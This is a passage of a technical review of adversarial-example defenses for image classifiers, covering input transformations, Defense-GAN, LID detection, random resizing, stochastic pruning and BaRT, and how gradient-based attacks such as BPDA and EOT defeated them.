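Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of altering an ImageNet photograph before classifying it:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of the image, enlarges them and averages the classifier's answers.
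- Bit-depth reduction stores each color value in 3 bits, which leaves eight possible values.
- JPEG compression saves the image at quality 75 out of 100, discarding fine detail.
- Total variance minimization drops about half the pixels at random and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing each one from the closest matches among a million.

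For total variance minimization, let *M* be 1 for the pixels kept and 0 for the others. The new image *z* solves

$$\min_z\ \|M\odot(z-x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

where TV adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and λ sets how strongly the method prefers a smooth result. An adversarial change tends to be small and scattered, so smoothing removes much of it. Quilting goes further, since the final image contains only pixels that the attacker never touched. The attacker can still influence which patches the method picks.

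Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be "non-differentiable and randomized". They expected median filtering, a common way to remove noise, to be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They also listed the resulting network's differentiability as a disadvantage of adversarial training. By this standard, a defense gets credit for disabling the attacks that existed in 2017, whether or not it removes any adversarial examples.

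In the main tests, the attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues measured the size of an attack as the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the image. At a ratio of 0.01, the strongest defenses kept accuracy above 60%. At 0.06, networks retrained on transformed images classified 41% to 50% of images correctly with cropping, 31% to 48% with total variance minimization and 31% to 40% with quilting, depending on the attack. In a test that was easier for the defenses, where the adversarial images came from a network trained on ordinary photographs, the best combination of defenses and classifier kept about 71% accuracy.

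Athalye and colleagues reproduced the results at 0.01 on a different classifier and then attacked each transformation. BPDA with the identity was enough against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. They attacked cropping with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws. They combined BPDA and EOT against total variance minimization and quilting because both are random and non-differentiable.

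Guo and colleagues had expected one part of quilting, an algorithm that finds the best seams between patches, to be hard to approximate with a differentiable function. But a quilted image looks roughly like the original, so the attack could use the identity function as its approximation and ignore the seams. On 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, the attack made the classifier predict a randomly chosen wrong class every time. The strongest defense had 0% accuracy at a ratio of 0.01, the smallest Guo and colleagues had considered.

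Their best objection, made to Athalye and colleagues, is that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who lacks complete information about the exact process. That may be true, and the study did not test it. But they had aimed for a defense that stays effective when the attacker has information about it, and they argued that their transformations would be hard to attack even for someone who knew them. They also criticized other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows its design. The white-box attack therefore addresses a claim they made, although it assumes an attacker who knows more than the one in their experiments. Secrecy had given limited protection anyway, since attackers who knew nothing of the quilting had already brought accuracy below 40% at a ratio of 0.06.

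### Defense-GAN

The partial success was against Defense-GAN. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator *G* that turns a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic image. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained one on clean images. To classify an input *x*, their system looks for the *z* whose image comes closest to *x*,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

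and passes *G*(*z*\*) to the classifier in place of *x*. A generator that has learned only clean images should be unable to reproduce the adversarial change. The system finds *z*\* approximately, with 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points.

To compute an exact gradient, the attacker has to work back through all 200 of those steps, multiplying large Jacobians along the way. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this becomes "increasingly prohibitive" as the number of steps grows. In their white-box tests on MNIST, four different classifiers kept 92% to 99% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack, even when the attacker knew the random starting points.

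Their tables show the same telltale sign as the thermometer results, with transferred attacks lowering accuracy more than white-box attacks. At a budget of 0.3, white-box FGSM left the four MNIST classifiers at 96% to 99% accuracy, while FGSM examples transferred from a substitute model left them at 88% to 94%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, one classifier scored 87.9% under the white-box attack and 47.9% under a transferred one.

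Athalye and colleagues began with a perfect version of the defense, one that always finds the closest image the generator can produce. They searched over *z* instead of over pixels:

$$\min_z\ \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

Here ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong answer, and *c* balances the two terms. Every candidate is already an image from the generator, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave it unchanged, and the attacker has to differentiate through the generator only once. The search always succeeded, with an average RMS change of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for fooling an undefended classifier. A generator whose images look clean can therefore still produce many adversarial examples. Another team working at the same time on a nearly identical defense found the same weakness and added adversarial training. The study did not evaluate that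 version.

The real Defense-GAN resisted this attack because its 200-step search doesn't find the closest image exactly. The small error moves the adversarial example to a nearby point where it no longer works. The attackers then used BPDA, replacing the whole search with the identity function when computing gradients. This succeeded on only 45% of inputs, with changes of up to 0.0051, and left accuracy at 55%. The result doesn't show whether the remaining inputs were safe or only resisted this attack, which relied on a crude approximation of the search. The test also used MNIST, the easiest of the datasets involved, and Samangouei and colleagues made no claim for CIFAR-10.

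### A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried to recognize adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, describes how fast the number of neighbors grows with distance from a point. If doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbors, the data around the point are two-dimensional; eight times as many means three dimensions. With *r_i* as the distance to the *i*-th nearest of *k* neighbors, the estimate satisfies

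$$\frac{1}{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_i}$$

The LID estimate is large when most of the neighbors are almost as far away as the farthest one. Ma and colleagues reasoned that clean images lie on a low-dimensional surface and that an attack, which can change every pixel, pushes an image off it. They measured the LID at every layer of a network, using 20 or 30 neighbors from a batch of 100 clean images, and trained a simple classifier on these measurements.

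The detector separated adversarial images from clean and randomly noisy ones very well in some tests. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. It scored 98.94% against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 and 82.38% against a one-step attack.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which few papers at the time did. They added the LID to the attack's objective to find images that were both misclassified and low in LID. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack failed 95.7% of the time against a detector that used one layer and every time against one that used all layers. They concluded that attacking the LID directly did not make detection harder.

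But the attack had no limit on the size of the change, so an attacker could submit a clean photograph of something else, which the classifier would label differently and the detector would normally pass. The attack's 100% failure rate therefore meant that its search was stuck. Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to the nearest neighbors. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current neighbors, but it doesn't account for other images replacing them as the input image changes.

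Their own attack ignored the detector and generated high-confidence adversarial examples, which the classifier gets wrong by a wide margin. Within a budget of 0.015, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these images as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified images. If flagged images count as successes for the defense, it withstood the attack on about 5% of inputs. This is probably the source of the 5% in the study's summary, although the summary lists that figure under a budget of 0.031.

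It is debatable whether the detector belongs in a list of broken defenses. Ma and colleagues wrote that their main goal was to describe adversarial examples, not to propose a pure defense, and they repeated this to Athalye and colleagues. They also used attacks at default settings and left variations in attack confidence to future work. It seems fair to exclude the detector from the count, which would leave five complete defeats and one partial defeat among six defenses. The adaptive test is still a useful example, because Ma and colleagues took the failure of their own attack as evidence that the detector was hard to evade.

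The result also bears on a question Athalye and colleagues raised, whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested examples at different confidence levels and examples transferred from another network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found LID ineffective on the transferred examples, which favors the by-product explanation.

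## Random resizing, random pruning and larger sets of random changes

The input transformations in the ICLR 2018 study combined randomness with steps that have no useful derivative. Two other defenses in that study relied almost entirely on randomness, so they show more clearly what randomness can do by itself.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two steps in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The first resizes the 299 × 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels. The second places the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. An image with side *r* fits in (332 − *r*)² positions, so the number of possible patterns is

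$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2 = 12{,}528$$

The classifier needs no retraining. With the two steps added, a network called Inception v3 still got 97.3% of the unaltered test images right. (The test used only images that the original networks classified correctly.)

Xie and colleagues expected a change tuned to one version of an image to fail on another. They acknowledged that the strongest possible attacker would consider every pattern at once, but called this "computationally impossible" and wrote that such an attack "may not even converge". The strongest attacker they tested used 21 fixed patterns, made from five sizes with up to five positions each. The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception v3 when the attacker builds examples on the original network, on one fixed pattern, or on all 21. DeepFool is another multi-step attack that looks for a small change.

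| Attack | Original network | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM), budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The lowest figure, 32.8%, became the defense's reported accuracy under attack, but the table gave reasons to doubt it. Using 21 patterns instead of one cut accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack by more than 34 points, so a wider choice of patterns might well have cut it further. That attack also left only 0.6% accuracy on the 21 patterns it was built for. It had overfitted to them, much as a model can memorize its training data and then fail on anything new.

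FGSM, a one-step attack, did more damage than the two multi-step attacks. This is often a sign of gradient masking, but the comparison is not quite fair here because FGSM used its whole perturbation budget, while the other two searched for the smallest change that works. Such a change barely moves the image across the decision boundary, and shifting the image by one pixel can bring it back.

In a smaller experiment, Xie and colleagues allowed only four padding positions. The attacker built adversarial examples using three of them, and the defense then used the fourth. Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack was 70.2%, and Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that even four patterns are effective. But the experiment measured how well the examples transfer to a pattern the attacker has not tried, and an attacker who knows the distribution can easily include all four.

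### Expectation over transformation

Four months earlier, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) had introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), a method for attacking across random changes. It was designed to fool classifiers that receive images of an object from a camera. The attacker cannot control the angle, the lighting or the camera's noise, but can describe how they vary. The same is true of the random changes made by a defense.

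Let *T* be the distribution of random transformations and *t* a single draw from it. The attacker looks for one altered image that does well on average:

$$\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(f(t(x')),y)\right]$$

The expectation is a weighted average, and the weights do not depend on *x′*. The gradient of the average is therefore the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from *m* random draws:

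$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(f(t(x')),y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_{x'} L(f(t(x')),y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_{x'} L(f(t_j(x')),y)$$

PGD then uses this estimate in place of the ordinary gradient. Resizing and padding are easy to differentiate because each output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of input pixels.

A large number of possible patterns doesn't make the attack impossible, because the attacker can estimate the average gradient from random draws. The estimate's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of draws. The error also depends on how much the gradients vary between draws, but not on how many patterns exist. Thirty draws estimate an average over 12,528 patterns about as well as an average over a million, if the gradients vary equally in both cases. The attacker also makes new draws at every step,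 so the image can't overfit to a fixed set.

The EOT paper tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise. Over 1,000 new random transformations of each image, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. The team also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. The team found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. Randomness can therefore make adversarial examples somewhat harder to build when the size of the change is limited.

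Random resizing gave very little protection. In the ICLR 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues applied EOT with 30 draws at each of 1,000 steps, within a budget of 0.031. The attack produced the chosen wrong class for every image, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten of ten draws. An image that fools the classifier on 90% of draws would pass this test only 35% of the time, so the altered images must have worked on nearly every pattern.

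### Stochastic activation pruning

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) puts the randomness inside the network. The idea came from game theory, where the best strategy against an opponent who knows your plan is often to choose at random.

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. Stochastic activation pruning, or SAP, draws from this list *r* times with replacement, choosing activation *h_j* with probability

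$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

SAP sets every activation it never drew to zero and scales up the rest:

$$h_j \ \rightarrow\ \frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^{r}}$$

The denominator is the probability of drawing *h_j* at least once, so dividing by it keeps the average value of *h_j* the same. For example, an activation that makes up 10% of a layer's total has a 65% chance of surviving ten draws, and SAP multiplies it by 1.54 if it does. Large activations usually survive, which is why SAP works on a trained network without retraining. On CIFAR-10, SAP lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.8% to 83.3%.

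Most of the original tests used FGSM, with the gradient averaged over 100 draws. Dhillon and colleagues also ran a multi-step attack that averaged ten draws at each step, so Athalye and colleagues were not quite right to write that the defense had faced only single-step attacks. Under the multi-step attack, accuracy was still 76.7% at a budget of 4/256. But the attack took only four steps of size 1/256. A pixel value could reach the edge of the budget only by moving the same way every time, so the attack could not make up for a wrong step.

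The same paper shows that 76.7% was far too high. The SAP network's accuracy was only 50.8% on examples made by running the multi-step attack on the undefended network. Transferred examples had also worked better than the direct attack against thermometer encoding and Defense-GAN. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the gap and explained it correctly: attacks on a SAP network are noisier and need much more computation. They estimated that averaging 1,000 draws for 512 images would take about six hours on eight graphics processors. If noise was holding back the direct attack, the test measured the attack's weakness, and the robust accuracy could not be above 50.8%.

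Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step and ran the attack for 500 steps. They also had to keep the gradient from exploding when a very small activation brought the denominator above close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

The original multi-step test also used ten draws per step, so averaging can't explain the gap between 76.7% and 9% at nearly the same budget. The extra steps and the numerical fix are more likely causes, although the two teams also used different networks.

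### The same attacks without averaging

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether the averaging had been necessary. Earlier attackers had broken five defenses by averaging gradients over multiple random draws per step, and every attack had succeeded on 100% of inputs. Gao and colleagues repeated these attacks with a single draw per step.

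| Defense | Original steps × draws | Steps with one draw each | Success with one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detector | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The last two defenses come from a 2020 study. The one with discontinuous activations is not random but keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the loss so jagged that the attackers had averaged gradients over random points nearby. The attacks on these two defenses needed many more steps without the averaging. The attack on pruning needed no more steps than before, and the attack on resizing needed only a fifth as many. For cropping, Gao and colleagues kept the number of steps but made each one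 a hundred times smaller.

PGD can do without explicit averaging because its steps add up. Write the gradient from one draw as *g* + *n_t*, where *g* is the true average and *n_t* is random noise. If the steps are small, the image hardly moves between them and *g* stays nearly constant. After *k* steps of size α, the total movement is about

$$\alpha k\,g + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k} n_t$$

The first term grows in proportion to *k*, but the noise grows only in proportion to √*k* because it partly cancels. One hundred small steps with one draw each therefore have roughly the same effect as one large step that averages 100 draws.

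PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, but the argument still holds. Suppose a single draw gives the right sign for a pixel value 60% of the time. Over 100 steps, about 60 go the right way and 40 go the wrong way, which moves the value a net 20 steps in the right direction. If we ignore the limit on how far the value can move, it ends up on the right side of its starting point about 97% of the time.

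These reruns are somewhat easier than the originals on ImageNet, because they accept any wrong label instead of a particular one. Gao and colleagues also found that EOT does help when there is enough randomness. They tested a defense that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixel values between 0 and 1. Attacks that aimed for a chosen class and used 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

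Random resizing and random pruning did not add much randomness. An ordinary PGD attack with enough steps, and with the numerical fix for pruning, would have exposed the weakness of both, without any special technique for random defenses. The original tests missed it because they used too few steps or patterns fixed in advance.

### A barrage of 25 transformations

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) proposed a defense, BaRT, that uses much more randomness. It has 25 kinds of image transformation, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, color changes and blurring. For each image, BaRT picks several at random, applies them in random order and varies their settings. Choosing *k* transformations out of *n* in order gives *n*!/(*n* − *k*)! sequences, or about 12 trillion for ten out of 25.

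BaRT was a better idea than random resizing because its long chains of strong transformations make the gradients vary more from one random draw to the next. As explained above, an estimated gradient gets worse only if that variation increases. A large number of possibilities should therefore not by itself make it very hard for an attacker to prepare, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that describes BaRT as a reply to EOT, suggests that it does.

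The original test was also better than most. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that it included an attack combining EOT with BPDA, which averaged up to 40 draws, according to a summary by the chip maker NVIDIA. BaRT still put the correct label among its five best guesses for 57.1% of attacked ImageNet images, and with ten transformations no attack aimed at a chosen class succeeded. Raff and colleagues described this as up to a 24-fold improvement in accuracy over earlier work, which implies an earlier accuracy of about 2.4%.

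The defense went unbroken until 2022, when *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner) examined how the test had computed its gradients. BaRT's creators helped with the details but could not release their code or model, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked it with 40 steps of PGD and EOT at a budget of 16/255, varying only how gradients passed through the transformations. Without an attack, accuracy was 88.1% for the full version and 87.4% for a version with only differentiable transformations.

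| Gradient through the transformations | Nearly full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network stand-ins, as in the original test | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

The original test used a small neural network to imitate each transformation, and some imitations were poor. Each output pixel of such a network can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping and enlarging a 224 × 224 image moves pixels much farther than that. The gradient also has to pass back through the whole chain of imitations, so errors build up and one bad imitation can spoil it. Pretending that the transformations did nothing gave a stronger attack than using the imitations. Many transformations also had exact derivatives, which the original test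 never used.

So the attack did not break BaRT completely, but 25.2% is only an upper bound on its accuracy under attack. That is below the 37.1% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained network on the same images and with the same budget. This reverses the ranking in the original paper, at least on the smaller dataset.

They then built the strongest defense of this kind they could, using only differentiable transformations and an automatic search for the best settings. Standard EOT left it with 70.8% accuracy, and their own attack left 6.3%. The improvement came from reducing the effect of noise in the gradient. For a well-behaved problem, the error of a noisy search after *T* steps is on the order of

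$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. Once the second term dominates, doubling σ means the attacker needs four times as many steps. Sitawarin and colleagues lowered σ by averaging the network's raw scores over the draws before computing the loss, and by using the gap between the best wrong score and the correct one as that loss. They also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and added momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step. Without momentum the attack left 51% accuracy. With momentum but the old loss it left 23%.

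AutoAttack, the sequence of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, barely lowered this defense's accuracy. The model scored 89.0% with no attack, 85.5% under AutoAttack combined with EOT, and 88.6% under AutoAttack's special mode for random models. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it, but a random model may have made that one error by chance. A tester who relied on AutoAttack here would have overstated robust accuracy by about 79 points, which is a good reason for RobustBench to exclude random defenses.

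A similar defense did better on CIFAR-10, with 29.9% accuracy under the new attack, compared with zero for an ordinary network. Random transformations may therefore give some real protection on small images, but that figure is also an upper bound, and adversarial training without randomness scored 45.3%.

### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues gave a more general reason to expect little from random preprocessing. A useful classifier should give the same answer to an ordinary image whichever transformation the defense draws, a property they call invariance. If invariance held perfectly for every input, including adversarial ones, then *F*(*t*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) for every draw *t*, and the defended classifier would be exactly as easy to fool as the undefended one. Defenders who use strong transformations normally retrain the network on transformed images to recover its accuracy, which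 makes it more invariant.

They illustrate the argument with a model that has a single input *x*. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *x* comes from a normal distribution with mean *y* and variance 1. The attacker may shift *x* by up to ε. There are four classifiers:

1. The undefended classifier answers with the sign of *x*. This is the best possible rule for unaltered inputs.
2. The defense adds a random number θ, with mean 1 and variance σ², and the classifier answers with the sign of *x* + θ. The mean of 1 imitates a transformation that shifts the data away from what the classifier learned.
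3. After retraining, the classifier corrects for the shift and answers with the sign of *x* + θ − 1.
4. With a majority vote over many draws, the remaining noise cancels out and the answer is again the sign of *x*.

Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and let *s* = √(1 + σ²). Without a defense, an input with label +1 stays correct under attack if *x* is greater than ε, which has probability Φ(1 − ε). The other label gives the same result by symmetry. Gao and colleagues divide this by Φ(1), the share of inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. For the first three classifiers, the resulting fractions are

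$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)}, \qquad \frac{\Phi(-\varepsilon/s)+\Phi((2-\varepsilon)/s)}{\Phi(0)+\Phi(2/s)}, \qquad \frac{\Phi((1-\varepsilon)/s)}{\Phi(1/s)}$$

and the fourth equals the first. The paper works out its own example at ε = 1. The table below is a new calculation from the same formulas, with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack, share of those first correct | Correct under attack, share of all inputs |
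|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The middle column shows the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe. Noise seems to add 3.5 points of robustness, retraining removes about half of that gain, and the majority vote removes the rest. They prove in their appendix that, for this model with ε and σ equal to 1, robustness measured this way falls steadily as the classifier regains invariance.

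The last column is robust accuracy in the usual sense, and here the noise does harm from the beginning. It makes the classifier wrong on 13 more inputs in every hundred before anyone attacks. Many of these were close to the threshold and easy to push across it. The other measure drops them from the count because they were never correct, so the inputs that remain look sturdier. At the paper's own setting of ε = 1, the share of all inputs that stay correct is exactly 50% for all four classifiers, so the whole apparent gain comes from the denominator. (With a budget above 1, noise does raise the share of all inputs. But by then the undefended classifier is right less than half the time under attack, and noise moves its score back toward 50%.)

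Gao and colleagues similarly write that the observed robustness results from errors the defense itself introduces, unlike the robustness from adversarial training. The model supports this especially clearly because its attacker always knows which direction to push the input. Noise can't hide that direction, so any protection would have to come from removing adversarial examples.

Real networks are more complicated, but experiments on the ten-class ImageNet subset support the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues defended a network with up to six of BaRT's transformations, then retrained it on transformed images. Accuracy on unaltered images rose above 90%, and the success rate of the same attack rose to nearly 100%. At those values, robust accuracy is close to zero whichever denominator one uses. With strong Gaussian noise, attacks aimed at a chosen class almost never worked on the original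 network but worked much more often after retraining.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Randomness has a better case against an attacker who can't compute gradients and must learn about the model by sending it inputs. Such an attacker can estimate a gradient by nudging the image in a random direction *u* and in the opposite direction, then comparing the two scores:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x+\beta u_i)-f(x-\beta u_i)}{2\beta}$$

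The nudge β has to be small, so the two scores are nearly equal and even slight randomness can exceed the difference between them. Suppose the true difference is 0.002 and the defense's randomness shifts each score by about 0.01. The noise in the difference is then about 0.014, seven times the true difference. To reduce the noise to half the true difference, the attacker would have to average about 200 comparisons, using 400 queries for a single direction. An attacker with the weights can instead compute the exact gradient for a given random draw in one backward pass.

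*Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and extends it to attacks that try random changes and keep the ones that raise the loss. If the score is noisy, the attacker often keeps a useless change because of a lucky draw, and the search becomes almost a random walk. Gu, Wei and colleagues randomly shuffled or dropped parts of the image inside a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Against three query-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, this balanced accuracy and resistance better than small added noise or random resizing did.

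The barrage experiments provide some independent support. Square, one of AutoAttack's four parts, uses only the model's outputs. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the four parts in sequence on their random defense, counting an image as broken if the model got it wrong even once. Adding Square lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 77.3%, although an attacker with gradients could lower it to 6.3%. This helps a defender whose attackers can only query the model. But when a query-based attack fails on a random model, a tester learns almost nothing about whether adversarial examples exist.

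Gu and colleagues argue that EOT would not make the attack succeed because it takes too many queries, and because the estimated gradients would still be wrong, since networks are highly non-linear. The first argument is convincing if the defender limits queries. The second seems weaker, since BaRT and the other defenses above are highly non-linear too, and averaged gradients worked against them.

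An attacker may also be able to avoid most of the queries. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker can sometimes work out a system's preprocessing from the outside, then average over it on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the distribution. Adversarial examples built on another network need no queries during the search, and randomness does not reliably stop them. One-step examples made on the plain Inception v3 cut the randomly resized version's accuracy to 52.4%, though that attacker had the exact weights of the underlying network, and examples made on a stand-in would probably do less damage. An attacker who can submit the same image many times needs only one favorable random draw.

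In a later article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and the same co-authors conclude that random preprocessing makes black-box attacks harder, but they found no evidence that it works against an attacker with white-box access. They make an exception for methods that use random noise to prove that a particular prediction is stable.

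## Defenses that had been tested with adaptive attacks and still failed

Most of the original tests described so far used attacks designed for other models. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defenses tested with an adaptive attack had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and found a stronger attack on every one.

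"Nearly all" is a slight overstatement, since their notes say that at least three of the thirteen papers had no analysis of adaptive attacks. They also chose the defenses for variety rather than at random. But they published the result for every defense they had selected, and the creators of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked. PGD, BPDA, EOT and other published methods were enough for all the attacks, so the creators had the right tools but had used them badly.

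### Choosing an objective for the attack

An attack on a classifier alters the image to increase a number called the objective. For an ordinary classifier, the usual loss works well as the objective. If the defense also includes a detector, the attacker has to design an objective that covers both parts, and several teams that tested their own defenses designed it badly.

Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. We can check this by imagining a search that always finds the highest possible value. If the image it finds could still fail to fool the system, the objective is wrong, and running the attack for longer won't help.

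One of the thirteen defenses, asymmetrical adversarial training, shows the problem. It has one detector per class, trained to give high scores to real images of that class and low scores to altered images of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The creators' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised

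$$\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x')$$

where *hᵢ* is the score from the detector for class *i* and *y* is the correct class. Suppose the classifier now labels an altered picture of a dog as a truck. The attack can reach a very high value by making the cat detector confident. But the system consults only the truck detector, which may still reject the image.

The second version has no separate classifier and answers with the class whose detector gives the highest score. The creators attacked it using the same objective. Suppose the dog detector scores 2 and the cat detector scores 1. An attack that raises the dog score to 9 and the cat score to 8 increases its objective from 1 to 8, but the system still answers "dog".

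For the first version, Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class *t* at a time and maximized

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases} z_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') & \text{while this is below } \kappa\\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

where *z* stands for the classifier's scores and κ is a small margin. The attack makes the classifier answer *t* and then works only on the detector for *t*. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 30% to 11%. A similar objective lowered the second version from 55% to 37%.

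Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to survive, and they believed the new figures were close to its true robustness. The defense had no obvious source of gradient masking, and doubling the number of attack steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

### Simpler attacks that did more damage

Their other advice mostly follows from keeping the attack simple. An attacker should compute gradients through the whole defense where possible, or find the one or two parts that decide the outcome. The attacker should also try different search methods and run each until it stops improving. A defender who trains on attacked images needs to generate them with an equally strong attack. The table shows how these changes affected five CIFAR-10 defenses.

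| Defense | Budget | Earlier attack | Stronger attack | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Larger steps, more steps, a second search method |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Removed numerically unstable logarithms |
| New training loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% | Aimed at the points that represent each class |
| Mixup inference | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% | Used the gradient of the whole defense at each step |
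| ME-Net | 0.031 | 35% | 15% | Averaged 40 random draws per step |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50% | 32% | Averaged 40 random draws per step |

Breaking the diverse ensemble required almost no analysis of how it worked. The original evaluation used ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the maximum allowed perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times larger, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and works back toward the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times lowered it to 0%.

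Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the classifier's answers. Its creators tested it with an adaptive attack that ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If the individual perturbations fail, their average is unlikely to succeed. Computing the gradient through all the blended images at every step reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network scores 42.5% without the blending, so the defense added only 1.4 percentage points.

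ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. The original evaluation restarted a BPDA attack many times but used only one random draw for each gradient. Gao and colleagues later showed that single draws are often enough if the steps are small and numerous, but here averaging 40 draws made the attack much stronger, though it also took 40 times as many gradient computations per step. The adversarially trained version ended at 32% accuracy under attack, below the more than 40% that adversarial training achieves on the same type of network without ME-Net. ME-Net's training method seems to have some benefit, since the attackers could not push the ordinarily trained classifier below 10% even with the pixel deletion removed.

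Tramèr and colleagues warn against copying their attacks as templates. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust.

### k-winners-take-all

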